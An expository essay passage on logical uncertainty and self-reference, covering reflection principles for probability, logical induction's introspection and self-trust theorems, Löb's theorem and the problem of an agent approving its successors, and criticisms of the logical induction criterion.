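The reasoner is thus certain of her probability to any number of decimal places, but need not be certain of its exact value. This means that Pr(L) must be exactly one half. If it were below one half, she would be certain that it was, and so certain of L. If it were above one half, she would be certain that it was, and so certain that L was false. When Pr(L) is one half, the principle makes her certain that it is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, but it does not make her certain whether it is below one half. She gives probability one half to its being below one half, as coherence requires, because that statement is equivalent to L.

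It still has to be shown that some assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The proof looks for a fixed point:

1. Take any coherent assignment P, and interpret the language's symbol "Pr" as referring to P.
2. Consider all the coherent assignments Q that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". There is at least one, because we can take a model of the other axioms and add P to it as the meaning of "Pr".
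3. Any weighted average of two such Qs is also certain of all those statements, so it qualifies too.
4. If a series of Ps approaches a limit, and a Q for each of them approaches a limit as well, then the limiting Q qualifies for the limiting P.
5. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a P that is one of its own Qs. This P is certain of the open-interval statements about itself.

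Step 4 depends on the intervals being open. Suppose successive Ps give a sentence probabilities 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, approaching 1/2. If the principle also covered statements like "the probability is at least 1/2", the Q for each of these Ps could give that statement probability 0, but a Q for the limit would have to give it probability 1. Open intervals avoid this jump because if the limit gives the sentence a probability strictly between a and b, so do all the Ps close enough to it.

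This solution violates Gaifman's condition, which says that the probability that some number has a property can't exceed the limit, as k grows, of the probabilities that one of the first k numbers has it. L itself is an example. If her probability for L is below one half, it must be below by at least 1/n for some number n. She gives probability one half to its being below, but for each particular n she is certain that the gap is smaller than 1/n. Her uncertainty about L comes from non-standard models in which her probability falls short of one half by an infinitely small amount. Campbell-Moore reports a more extreme failure in this construction, where the reasoner is certain that some number has a property but, for every finite list of numbers, gives probability 0 to any of them having it.

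No program can compute the assignment to arbitrary accuracy either, because the assignment is coherent over arithmetic. Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find one. So the principle describes an ideal of self-knowledge for a coherent reasoner, who has no logical uncertainty about anything a finite calculation can settle.

### Leaving the sentence unsettled

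Campbell-Moore starts from Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages and leaves some without a truth value. Caie had proposed a similar extension of Kripke's theory to probability in 2011. Campbell-Moore's model contains several possible worlds and specifies, for each one, how likely the agent there considers every world to be. In one example, someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. Suppose the ball is blue, so the agent learns only that it is not yellow. The first stage settles whether "the ball is blue" is true at each world. The second can then settle that "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2" is true, and the third that the agent is certain of this probability.

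The rule for probabilities allows for sentences that are not yet settled. Suppose a sentence is so far true in worlds with a total weight of one third, false in worlds with another third, and neither in the rest. Its probability is then definitely at least 0.3 and below 0.7. Whether it is at least 0.5 depends on the remaining worlds, so the rule leaves that open. Later stages can assign more truth values but never withdraw them, so the process eventually reaches a point where another stage changes nothing.

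The process can't settle L without first settling whether L's probability is below one half, which requires settling L. Since it starts with nothing settled, it never settles L in any world. The model assigns L only a range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, which seems similar to Bowen's suspended judgment.

Campbell-Moore keeps a form of exact self-knowledge but restates it with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least a, then the agent is certain of this. Here "true" applies only to statements that the process has settled in their favour, and neither "Pr(L) < 1/2" nor "Pr(L) ≥ 1/2" is true in this sense. The argument against L needed one of the two to trigger the agent's self-knowledge, so it fails. The account also satisfies a suitable version of Gaifman's condition, as long as the underlying measures are countably additive (the probability that one of infinitely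 many exclusive alternatives holds is the sum of their probabilities).

However, it gives up part of coherence. Because L is unsettled, "L or not L" is unsettled too, so the agent doesn't give probability 1 to a truth of propositional logic. And although the model provides a way to interpret statements about probability, it doesn't describe a reasoner who could work out her probabilities. Every world in it contains the standard natural numbers, so ordinary arithmetic has the same truths in all of them, and the agent can't be uncertain about whether, for example, 1,763 is prime.

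### Approaching the threshold

In logical induction, a program computes the reasoner's probabilities for each day n. She learns from a second program, the deductive process, which lists the theorems of a fixed theory little by little, day after day. A statement about her probabilities is an ordinary mathematical statement, so the deductive process can eventually settle it. A series of sentences L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on replaces the single sentence L, where Lₙ is true if and only if she gives Lₙ a probability below one half *on day n*.

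Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general theorem about her knowledge of her own probabilities, which they call introspection. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down efficiently, and lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that a program can compute efficiently from her prices, meaning her probabilities treated as prices for bets. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ > 0 that shrink towards 0. Then there are errors εₙ > 0, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day n:

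- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8 and today's margin is 0.01. If her probability for today's sentence is 0.7, she should be nearly certain that it lies within the bounds, and if it is 0.5, nearly certain that it doesn't. If it is 0.605, the theorem doesn't constrain her. The theorem includes a margin because she may be unable to tell which side of a bound her probability is on when it is very close. The errors allow for the time she needs to learn how statements about her probabilities work, and there is no guarantee that she has learned this yet for any one sentence on any one day.

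This is weaker than the reflection principle, which requires complete certainty about every sentence, but a program can achieve this weaker property. The paradox resistance theorem covers the liar sentences Lₙ. For any rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, if the theory proves for every n that Lₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Lₙ) < p, then the probability Pₙ(Lₙ) converges to p.

The reason is that a trader, meaning a betting strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, could exploit anything else. If the price of Lₙ stays at 0.3, every Lₙ is true. The trader can buy a share for 30 cents, wait until the deductive process proves the sentence, collect a dollar, and then buy a share in that day's sentence. It makes 70 cents each time and never has more than 30 cents at risk. If the price stays at 0.7, every Lₙ is false, and the trader can sell a share for 70 cents, wait for the disproof,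 and repeat. Either way, its profits grow without limit while its risk stays bounded. The logical induction criterion, the requirement that defines a logical inductor, forbids exactly this combination. The same strategies work against a price that keeps returning to 0.49 or 0.51, though the profit per share differs.

A trader who buys whenever the price is below one half and sells otherwise would win at every possible price, like the bookie who can read a person's exact probability for L. No reasoner could satisfy the criterion if it had to protect her against this trader. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude him by requiring that the amount a trader buys or sells vary continuously with the price. A permitted trader could buy one share at any price up to 0.49, buy less as the price rises towards 0.50, buy nothing at 0.50, and then sell increasing amounts, reaching one share at 0.51.

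Their algorithm can find a price that satisfies this trader. It uses a rule that adds the number of shares he orders to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1, and it looks for a price that the rule leaves unchanged. At 0.3 he buys one share, so the rule gives 1.3, cut to 1. At 0.7 he sells one, which gives −0.3, cut to 0. Only 0.5 is unchanged, because he orders no shares there. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a price exists for any continuous strategy, even one that trades many sentences at once. No such price exists for the forbidden trader, because he buys a share at every price below 0.5 and sells one at 0.5 itself. Requiring continuity here serves the same purpose as using open intervals in the proof of the reflection principle, which is to rule out anything that depends on knowing the probability exactly.

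Other traders can react more sharply near one half, so the price has to get closer and closer to one half as the days pass. But if it were exactly one half every day, every Lₙ would be false, and a trader who sold shares without looking at the price would make 50 cents on each. The price must therefore sometimes be slightly below one half and sometimes at or above it, with no pattern that an efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold of 80% and a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, you have reason to expect the scanner to show that you won't, and vice versa. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

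This also changes Caie's problem with calibration. If we group the sentences by their *exact* prices, calibration still fails, since every Lₙ priced at 0.4999 is true and every one priced at 0.5001 is false. But the sentences priced near one half can be true about half the time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the frequency of truth among the liar sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to the threshold. Logical induction does, however, give up some accuracy for coherence. Caie's more accurate combination, one half for L and 1 for its negation, would let a trader sell both shares for $1.50 and pay out only $1, so a logical inductor's prices for Lₙ and its negation have to approach a total of 1.

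A logical inductor is also, in effect, certain in the limit that she is an anti-expert about each Lₙ, since a theorem implies it. This doesn't violate Egan and Elga's bound, because it assumes that she knows which side of one half her probability is on. Christiano's reasoner avoids the bound in the same way, but she remains undecided about L forever. A logical inductor is undecided about Lₙ only until she or the deductive process has computed precisely enough what probability she gave it on day n. Her probability for it then moves to 0 or 1.

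### Knowing a belief and judging it

A logical inductor's self-knowledge is an ability to predict the output of its own program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its estimate of its own probability for a sentence approaches that probability, using the same theorem that shows its estimates respect any other provable relation among numbers. The ability is still substantial. It covers every efficiently described sequence of sentences and still works for paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own beliefs, which is more than a list of its past beliefs would provide.

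However, a program can be right about what it believes even when those beliefs are badly wrong. For example, a program could give probability 0.9 to "n is prime" for every n, and probability 1 to the claim that it does so. It would describe its own beliefs about these sentences perfectly, but almost all large numbers are composite. Such a program is not a logical inductor, because a trader could profit by selling shares in "n is prime". The trader would be exploiting the program's errors about numbers, which correcting its beliefs about itself would not fix.

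A logical inductor can go wrong for a while too. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can replace all its probabilities on day 23 with 0, and it will still satisfy the criterion. On that day it gives probability 0 to "1 + 1 = 2", and also to the true statement that it does so. The introspection theorem permits this because the errors εₙ only need to be small eventually. If we corrected only the second mistake, by making the inductor certain on day 23 that its probability for "1 + 1 = 2" was 0, its beliefs about itself would be more accurate, but its belief about arithmetic would be no more reasonable.

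The student from the first section who reports that she is "about fifty-fifty" on whether 1,763 is prime is in a similar position. Checking her bets can confirm that report, but not whether she relied on the right frequency of primes. She could also say something about her belief in the formal language, for example that it is within 0.1 of the truth, and a logical inductor would assign that statement a probability too. But someone first has to decide that closeness to the truth is the right test, and the introspection theorem doesn't help with that decision.

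## Trusting one's own future reasoning

The student who is fifty-fifty about 1,763 expects ten more divisions to give her a better answer. A reasoner that accepts only what it can prove has trouble justifying even that modest expectation because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, a theory can prove "if S is provable in this theory, then S" only if it also proves S.

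One might have hoped that a theory could prove this conditional for every S, as a way of establishing its own reliability. Löb's theorem restricts the conditional to sentences for which nobody needs it. Peano arithmetic proves that 1,763 is composite, so it also proves, trivially, that if it can prove this then it is true. It cannot prove the same conditional for "1,763 is prime" unless it is inconsistent. A short proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

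1. Suppose that a theory T proves "if T proves S, then S", but does not prove S.
2. Add "not S" to T as an axiom, and call the result T*. T* is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of S in T.
3. T* contains both the conditional and "not S", so it proves that T does not prove S.
4. Arithmetic can carry out the reasoning of step 2, so T* can go on to prove that T* is consistent.
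5. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T* cannot do this. The supposition was therefore false, and T proves S.

### An agent that needs proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an agent that acts only on proofs and can replace itself with a successor. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), by James Payor, gives a compact version of the problem. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether, given the source code of another program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. We want the program to take the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, as long as every chain of successors keeps taking the chocolate.

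Call a program good if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, all of them take the chocolate. An obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if there is a proof in T that Y is good. If everything T proves is true, this program is good. But will it accept an exact copy of itself? T would have to prove that every program the copy accepts is good. Since the copy accepts whatever T proves good, T would have to prove, for every Y:

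if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.

Now suppose Y is a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the conditional for Y only if it also proves that Y is good. But Y is not good, and T can prove that it is not. A consistent T therefore can't prove the conditional, so the copy is never approved.

The agent could give its successor a weaker theory instead. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that every program Tₙ proves good is good. For each theory Tₙ, let Aₙ be the program of the same design that accepts whatever Tₙ proves good. A₁ accepts A₀, because A₀ takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that T₀ proves good, and T₁ has an axiom that those programs are good. A₂ accepts A₁ for the same reason, so a chain that begins with A₃ can continue through A₂ and A₁ to A₀. After A₀, only simpler programs can follow, such as one that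 takes the chocolate and rejects every successor. Starting with a higher n allows more generations, but only finitely many, and the agent would have to rely on less mathematics each time it improved itself.

Löb's theorem does allow the conditional for any Y that T has already proved good, so the agent could in principle vet in advance everything its successor might accept. But in *Vingean Reflection*, a report that MIRI released in 2015, Fallenstein and Soares explain that an agent able to predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, and the reasoning it requires Vingean reflection. An online encyclopedia entry, *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People could have good grounds for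 believing that Deep Blue was trying to win, from the way it searched through possible games, without being able to predict its moves. In the formal setting, the agent may mention its successor's actions only in general statements such as "every program it accepts is good", which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act on formal proofs alone, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

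Payor's solution changes what the program has to prove. Call a program certified if it takes the chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, T *proves* that this particular successor is certified. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", which the diagonalization lemma permits. The new program accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is certified. T proves that the new program is certified, since it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is certified. The new program therefore accepts its copy, as well as the original design and every successor that the original design accepted.

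The method does not accept a program that requires only a proof that a proof exists, although such a program would be harmless if T proves only truths. Payor calls the method brittle and grants that it does not let the program trust its own theory. To conclude that the hundredth program in a chain will take the chocolate, one still has to assume that T's proofs are correct. The program's designer can make that assumption, but the program itself works without it.

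### Expecting what one will come to expect

A reasoner who works with probabilities can ask what her later probabilities are likely to be and how far she should defer to them. This is weaker than asking for proof that her later conclusions will be true.

For this, Garrabrant and colleagues need expected values for quantities that mathematics fixes but the reasoner doesn't know. One such quantity is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Another is the probability that her own program will output on a later day. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, her expected value on day n is

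Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

If she is certain on day 10 that X is 0.35, the first four terms are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 0.4. The sum gains one term each day, so it becomes finer. The more familiar method, multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results, can fail here because a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value might give several values a high probability, and the total could exceed 1.

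Now let f(n) be some later day, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. Let Xₙ be quantities and φₙ sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and read "≈" as "the difference shrinks to 0 as n grows". Garrabrant and colleagues prove two equalities. The first concerns expected future expectations, and the second, which follows from it, they call "no expected net update":

- Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)")
- Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)")

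Suppose a reasoner thinks that tomorrow's probability for a sentence will be either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so her probability today should be about 0.5. If she repeatedly gave 0.7 in such cases, a trader could sell shares at 70 cents and buy them back the next day for 50 cents on average. If the next day's price averaged 70 cents instead, her forecasts of her own prices would be wrong, and a different trader could profit by betting against those forecasts.

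Standard probability theory guarantees something similar for someone who expects to learn whether e is true and revise her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Her probability for A today is Pr(A | e) × Pr(e) + Pr(A | not e) × Pr(not e), the weighted average of the probabilities she may end up with. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to changes of mind that come from thinking longer.

The equalities do not amount to trust, however. Suppose that the student will toss a coin tonight and that, through some quirk, heads will leave her 90% sure that a number is prime and tails 10% sure. Her expected probability is 0.5 and so is today's, as required, but waking up 90% sure would be no sign that the number is prime. The self-trust theorem excludes this:

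Eₙ("1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)").

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, pₙ is any threshold that she can compute efficiently from her prices, and "≳" means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to 0". Ind is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ, rises steadily to 1 across a narrow band just above pₙ, and stays at 1 beyond that band. Roughly, her current probability for φ, conditional on her later giving φ a probability above p, is at least p.

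Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is 0.8. She has a one-half chance of ending up at 0.9, so the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. She must therefore give a probability of at least 0.4 to "φ is true and tomorrow I'll be at 0.9". The student with the coin would give it only 0.25.

The theorem uses a band instead of a sharp cut-off because of the liar sentences. Let φₙ be true if and only if her probability for it on day f(n) is below one half. If that probability is one half or more, φₙ is false, so with a sharp cut-off the theorem would require her to be at least 50% confident of a sentence that she could see was false. A logical inductor instead gives φₙ a very low probability if she supposes that her later probability will be exactly one half, and a probability of about one half if she supposes only that it will be extremely close to one half. She can therefore trust her later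 self in general and still expect to do better than that self on a paradox.

### Van Fraassen's Reflection, forgetting and drugs

Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm of this kind for people in 1984. His principle, called Reflection, is that today's belief, given that tomorrow's will be r, should be r:

Pr_today(φ | Pr_tomorrow(φ) = r) = r.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time, similar to the trades of someone who sells today and buys back tomorrow. The self-trust theorem gives only a lower bound, but applying it to "not φ" gives an upper bound too. A logical inductor thus satisfies an approximate version of Reflection, with a narrow range in place of the exact future probability r.

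Philosophers have two standard kinds of counterexample to Reflection. In the first, a person expects to forget something. Suppose the student learned today that 1,763 is 41 × 43, but knows that in a year she will have forgotten this and will again put the chance that 1,763 is prime at one half. Reflection requires her to put it at one half now, although she has the factors in front of her. In the second, she knows that someone will slip her a drug tonight that makes people 99% sure that any given odd number is prime. Reflection requires her to be 99% sure today, but surely she shouldn't be.

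By assumption, a logical inductor never forgets. Its deductive process, which lists the theorems of its theory day by day, never retracts a theorem, and the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has the whole history available when it computes each day's prices. The model therefore has no equivalent of a person forgetting the factors of 1,763 over the course of a year.

The self-trust theorem also excludes drugging by assumption, though less completely. In the theorem, "P_f(n)(φₙ)" stands for the number that the reasoner's program yields when it runs correctly, so the model doesn't cover tampering with the machine. It can represent drugging only as part of the program itself. For example, the logical inductor whose prices are all 0 on day 23 can be thought of on day 22 as a reasoner about to be drugged. The theorem requires nothing of it on day 22, because it tolerates any finite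 number of failures. If such failures recurred forever on a schedule that a trader could compute, the trader would buy underpriced theorems each time, and the program would not be a logical inductor.

The student who has heard about the drug compares tonight's state of mind with tomorrow's and judges that tomorrow's will be worse. This comparison, which the model leaves out, is already a small part of assessing standards. The self-trust theorem doesn't need it because every future state it covers comes from the same program, with more theorems and more time. Within the model, only the liar sentences put the later self's judgment in doubt, and the theorem addresses them explicitly.

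### What a logical inductor believes about consistency and halting

The ladder of theories arose because a consistent theory like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic can still come to assign high probability to limited statements of that consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, one such statement is that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probability for this statement on day n converges to 1 as n grows. With f(n) = 10ⁿ, for instance, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of up to 10ⁿ symbols leads to a contradiction eventually stays close to 1, long before anyone could check all those proofs.

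The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including stronger ones. An inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic will become confident that set theory yields no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length, provided that set theory is in fact consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues say that this result alone is unimpressive, because a program that presumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. But that program could not recognise inconsistent theories in good time. If an efficient program writes out a series of inconsistent theories, one a day, a logical inductor's probability that the day's theory is inconsistent converges to 1, even if the shortest contradiction in each is far too long to find.

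Peano arithmetic's outright consistency, meaning that it has no contradiction of any length, is a different matter because the theory neither proves nor refutes it. A logical inductor never becomes certain about a sentence that its theory neither proves nor refutes (a property called non-dogmatism), so its limit probability for outright consistency is strictly between 0 and 1. If that probability is 0.8, the remaining 0.2 belongs to models in which a contradiction has a "proof" whose length is a non-standard number. Ruling out contradictions of every ordinary length does not reduce this 0.2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a philosopher who confidently answers any particular question about contradictions but starts talking about non-standard numbers when asked about consistency in general.

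Because the inductor keeps some probability for every sentence consistent with its theory, one can condition its beliefs on any such sentence and still have a logical inductor. Even conditioning it on "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a well-behaved reasoner about arithmetic with that sentence as an extra axiom.

Beliefs about whether programs halt, meaning whether they ever finish, follow the same pattern. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program. A logical inductor does not contradict him, but it learns a good deal:

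- If an efficient procedure writes out one program a day and all of them halt, the inductor's probability on day n that the n-th program halts converges to 1. The programs may take as long as they like.
- If its theory proves that none of them halts, the probability converges to 0.
- If none of them halts but the theory can't prove it, the probability that the n-th program halts *within f(n) steps* converges to 0, for any computable f.

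Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in the reasoner's theory, the program runs for ever and she never becomes certain that it will. But she does stop expecting it to finish within 10ⁿ steps, or within any other number of steps she can compute.

### How much of Löb's obstacle is left

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the reasoner gives φ a probability of only 0.5, but accepts that if she comes to give it 0.9, it is about 90% likely. An agent that works by proof can accept the corresponding conditional only when it has already proved φ. A logical inductor can extend this trust, without settling any of the sentences first, to every sequence of sentences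 it can efficiently describe. This is what the Vingean principle requires, and it improves on the ladder.

The self-trust theorem also falls well short of justifying approval of a successor. One problem is that the trust is asymptotic. The theorem guarantees that errors shrink but does not specify how fast, so small errors can add up along a chain of successors. A reader of Payor's post asked whether probabilities could replace proofs if the chances of failure shrank fast enough along the chain. If the chances are 1/100, 1/200, 1/400 and so on, the whole infinite chain succeeds with probability above 98%. But if the n-th successor fails with probability 1/(n + 1), the chances also shrink to 0, yet the probability that the first 99 successors all succeed is only 1%.

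In his reply, Payor calls logical induction the best approach he knows to computable probabilities that have some claim to making sense. He adds that it guarantees only that its bad stretches are finite. This kind of trust also holds only on average. A calibrated reasoner who is 90% sure of each of ten claims expects to be wrong about one of them, and being right on average helps little if that one is whether a successor is safe.

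Trusting one's future beliefs also does not guarantee good actions. Suppose the reasoner wrongly thinks that accepting a certain successor would be a disaster, and so never accepts one like it. Bets on what would have happened never pay out, so no trader can make money by correcting her. The theorem covers only the same program at a later date, whereas a successor worth building would presumably run a different program with different rules for forming beliefs.

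### Theorems about agents that leave themselves alone

Demski and colleagues address actions directly by counting one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties have no motive to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

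Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $10. On tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has come up heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. Such an agent should have no need to modify itself to bind its future choices, because it already does what it would have committed to.

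The theorem follows almost immediately if the agent picks its whole plan of action at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a plan's value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. Any plan that includes self-modification is then only as good as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has fixed every future action in advance has no later self to trust.

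They therefore turn to an agent that chooses each action separately, without knowing exactly what it will choose elsewhere. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that it presses a button twice, with no memory of the first press at the second, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other press is red, then red is worth $4 to it and green only $2. It presses red, and would gladly have modified itself beforehand. A tiling theorem has to assume such cases away. The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* assumes, among other things, that:

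- each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one situation and cannot trigger further modifications;
- the agent knows that its later action will be whatever its decision rule selects, though not which action that is;
- it values "whatever my rule selects" at least as highly as the best specific action it could name now.

Given these and two further conditions, on fairness and coordination, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This result depends heavily on the last of the listed assumptions. Suppose an agent values one particular future move at 0.7, but values "whatever I'll choose" at only 0.65 because it doubts its own calculations. It would then rather force that move now. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They say it nearly violates the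 Vingean principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note, relaxes this condition. If the agent undervalues its own future choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to it. To remove the motive to self-modify entirely, the error must shrink to 0 as the agent learns, uniformly over all available modifications. The theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee this, because they cover only one efficiently described sequence at a time.

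Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a natural candidate for the missing account of how an agent estimates its own choices, but report that it doesn't yet support a suitable updateless agent. Part of the difficulty is that a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs over its earlier ones, while an updateless agent decides by the beliefs it started with. A logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent bound by them would choose more or less arbitrarily. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts on its improved beliefs unless it has a good reason not to. They conjecture some extra conditions that might produce one, but have no theorem showing that they do.

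Two later works loosen other parts of the set-up. In *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended, while the second gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that people can establish properties of a program that rewrites itself if every change it makes to itself has to carry a proof. As in Payor's construction, each change comes with its own proof, so nobody has to vouch for all future changes in advance.

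Demski has since put the question of the changed successor in terms of logical induction. The page *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, describes a model for studying when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. If both learn from Peano arithmetic, they will end up agreeing about everything it proves or refutes. They may still disagree for ever about the sentences it leaves open, even if each satisfies the logical induction criterion and trusts its own later beliefs.

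## Limited time: what holds at a finite stage, and deciding what to think about

The theorems about a logical inductor's self-knowledge and self-trust guarantee only that its errors shrink to 0 in the limit. They don't bound the error on the particular day someone consults it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of daily probabilities differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Setting every probability to 0 on day 23, or even replacing all the probabilities for the first 10^100 days, would therefore still leave a logical inductor.

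The proof turns a trader that exploits the altered sequence into one that exploits the original. The new trader makes no trades on the altered days. Afterwards, it uses a built-in list of the altered prices to place the same orders the first trader would have placed. Their results differ only by what the first trader made or lost on finitely many days, which is a bounded amount. So if the first trader has unbounded gains and bounded losses, so does the second.

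So no record of a program's output, however long, can show whether the program is a logical inductor. A program would qualify if it gave every sentence a probability of one half for 10^100 days and then switched to Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, but not if it ran their algorithm for that long and then gave every sentence one half forever.

### How long one would have to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues do not calculate when their algorithm's probabilities become good. They leave its run time open because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices (it finds each day's prices by brute-force search). They expect that a reasoner who computes for longer each day needs fewer days to converge, but they leave measuring this trade-off to later work.

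Whatever the reasoner's design, no program can name, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the reasoner's probability for the sentence stays within that margin of its final value. With such a program, one could compute the reasoner's final probabilities to any accuracy. To find one to within 1%, for example, one would ask for the day, run the reasoner up to it and read off the probability. But the final probabilities are coherent over arithmetic, and Mercier and colleagues show that no program can compute coherent probabilities over arithmetic.

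Garrabrant and colleagues prove something stronger, that no program can do this even for theorems alone. Suppose one could name, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which φ's probability stays above 1 − ε. Given an arbitrary sentence, run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the program names for ε, on which the sentence's probability is 1 − ε or less.

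If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not a theorem, a logical inductor's limit probability for it is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Either way, one search ends and we learn whether the sentence is provable. No program can decide that for every sentence of arithmetic, so the program that computes the days can't exist.

For each theorem there is still a day after which its probability stays above 99%, but there can be no general method for finding that day.

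### Is the criterion too weak?

The most detailed published criticism starts from this lack of a timetable. Its author, who signs as IAFF User 240, accepts the theorems but objects to the definition behind them. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader make unlimited profits, but it does not limit how long the reasoner may take to stop one. We therefore can't infer anything about how a program behaves at any finite time from the fact that it is a logical inductor.

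The trouble gets worse when we care about many patterns at once. For each pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, there is a day by which the reasoner has learned it to within a given tolerance. But there need not be a day by which she has learned all of them, and Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, which admits one more trader to its market each day, has admitted only finitely many on any given day. (Mathematicians call this pointwise convergence, as opposed to uniform convergence.)

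The critic compares two ways of approximating the square root of 2. Newton's method, starting from 1, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of the answer. The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tries them one at a time. It also eventually comes as close as one likes, but it is useless in practice, because the first trillion fractions on the list might all lie between 5 and 6. The critic suspects that a method could satisfy the criterion and still be like the second.

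One reply in the discussion thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* is that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, so the complaint would count against those too. This reply is weaker than it looks, because if an algorithm takes n² steps, we can calculate the number of steps for n = 1,000, while no computable formula exists for the convergence of a logical inductor's beliefs. Another commenter makes much the same point, that an asymptotic result is encouraging when good finite results tend to accompany it, but the most obvious finite results provably cannot hold for logical induction.

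A better reply is that uniform convergence is too strong a requirement. The three digits of π that begin at some very remote place have 1,000 possible values, and a reasoner who can't tell which is right gives each a probability of about one in a thousand. Some trader has the right answer written into his program, so he buys at a tenth of a cent and collects a dollar. On any day there are questions like this that the reasoner hasn't reached, so some trader can always profit at her expense. It would be unreasonable to count each such profit as a mistake of hers.

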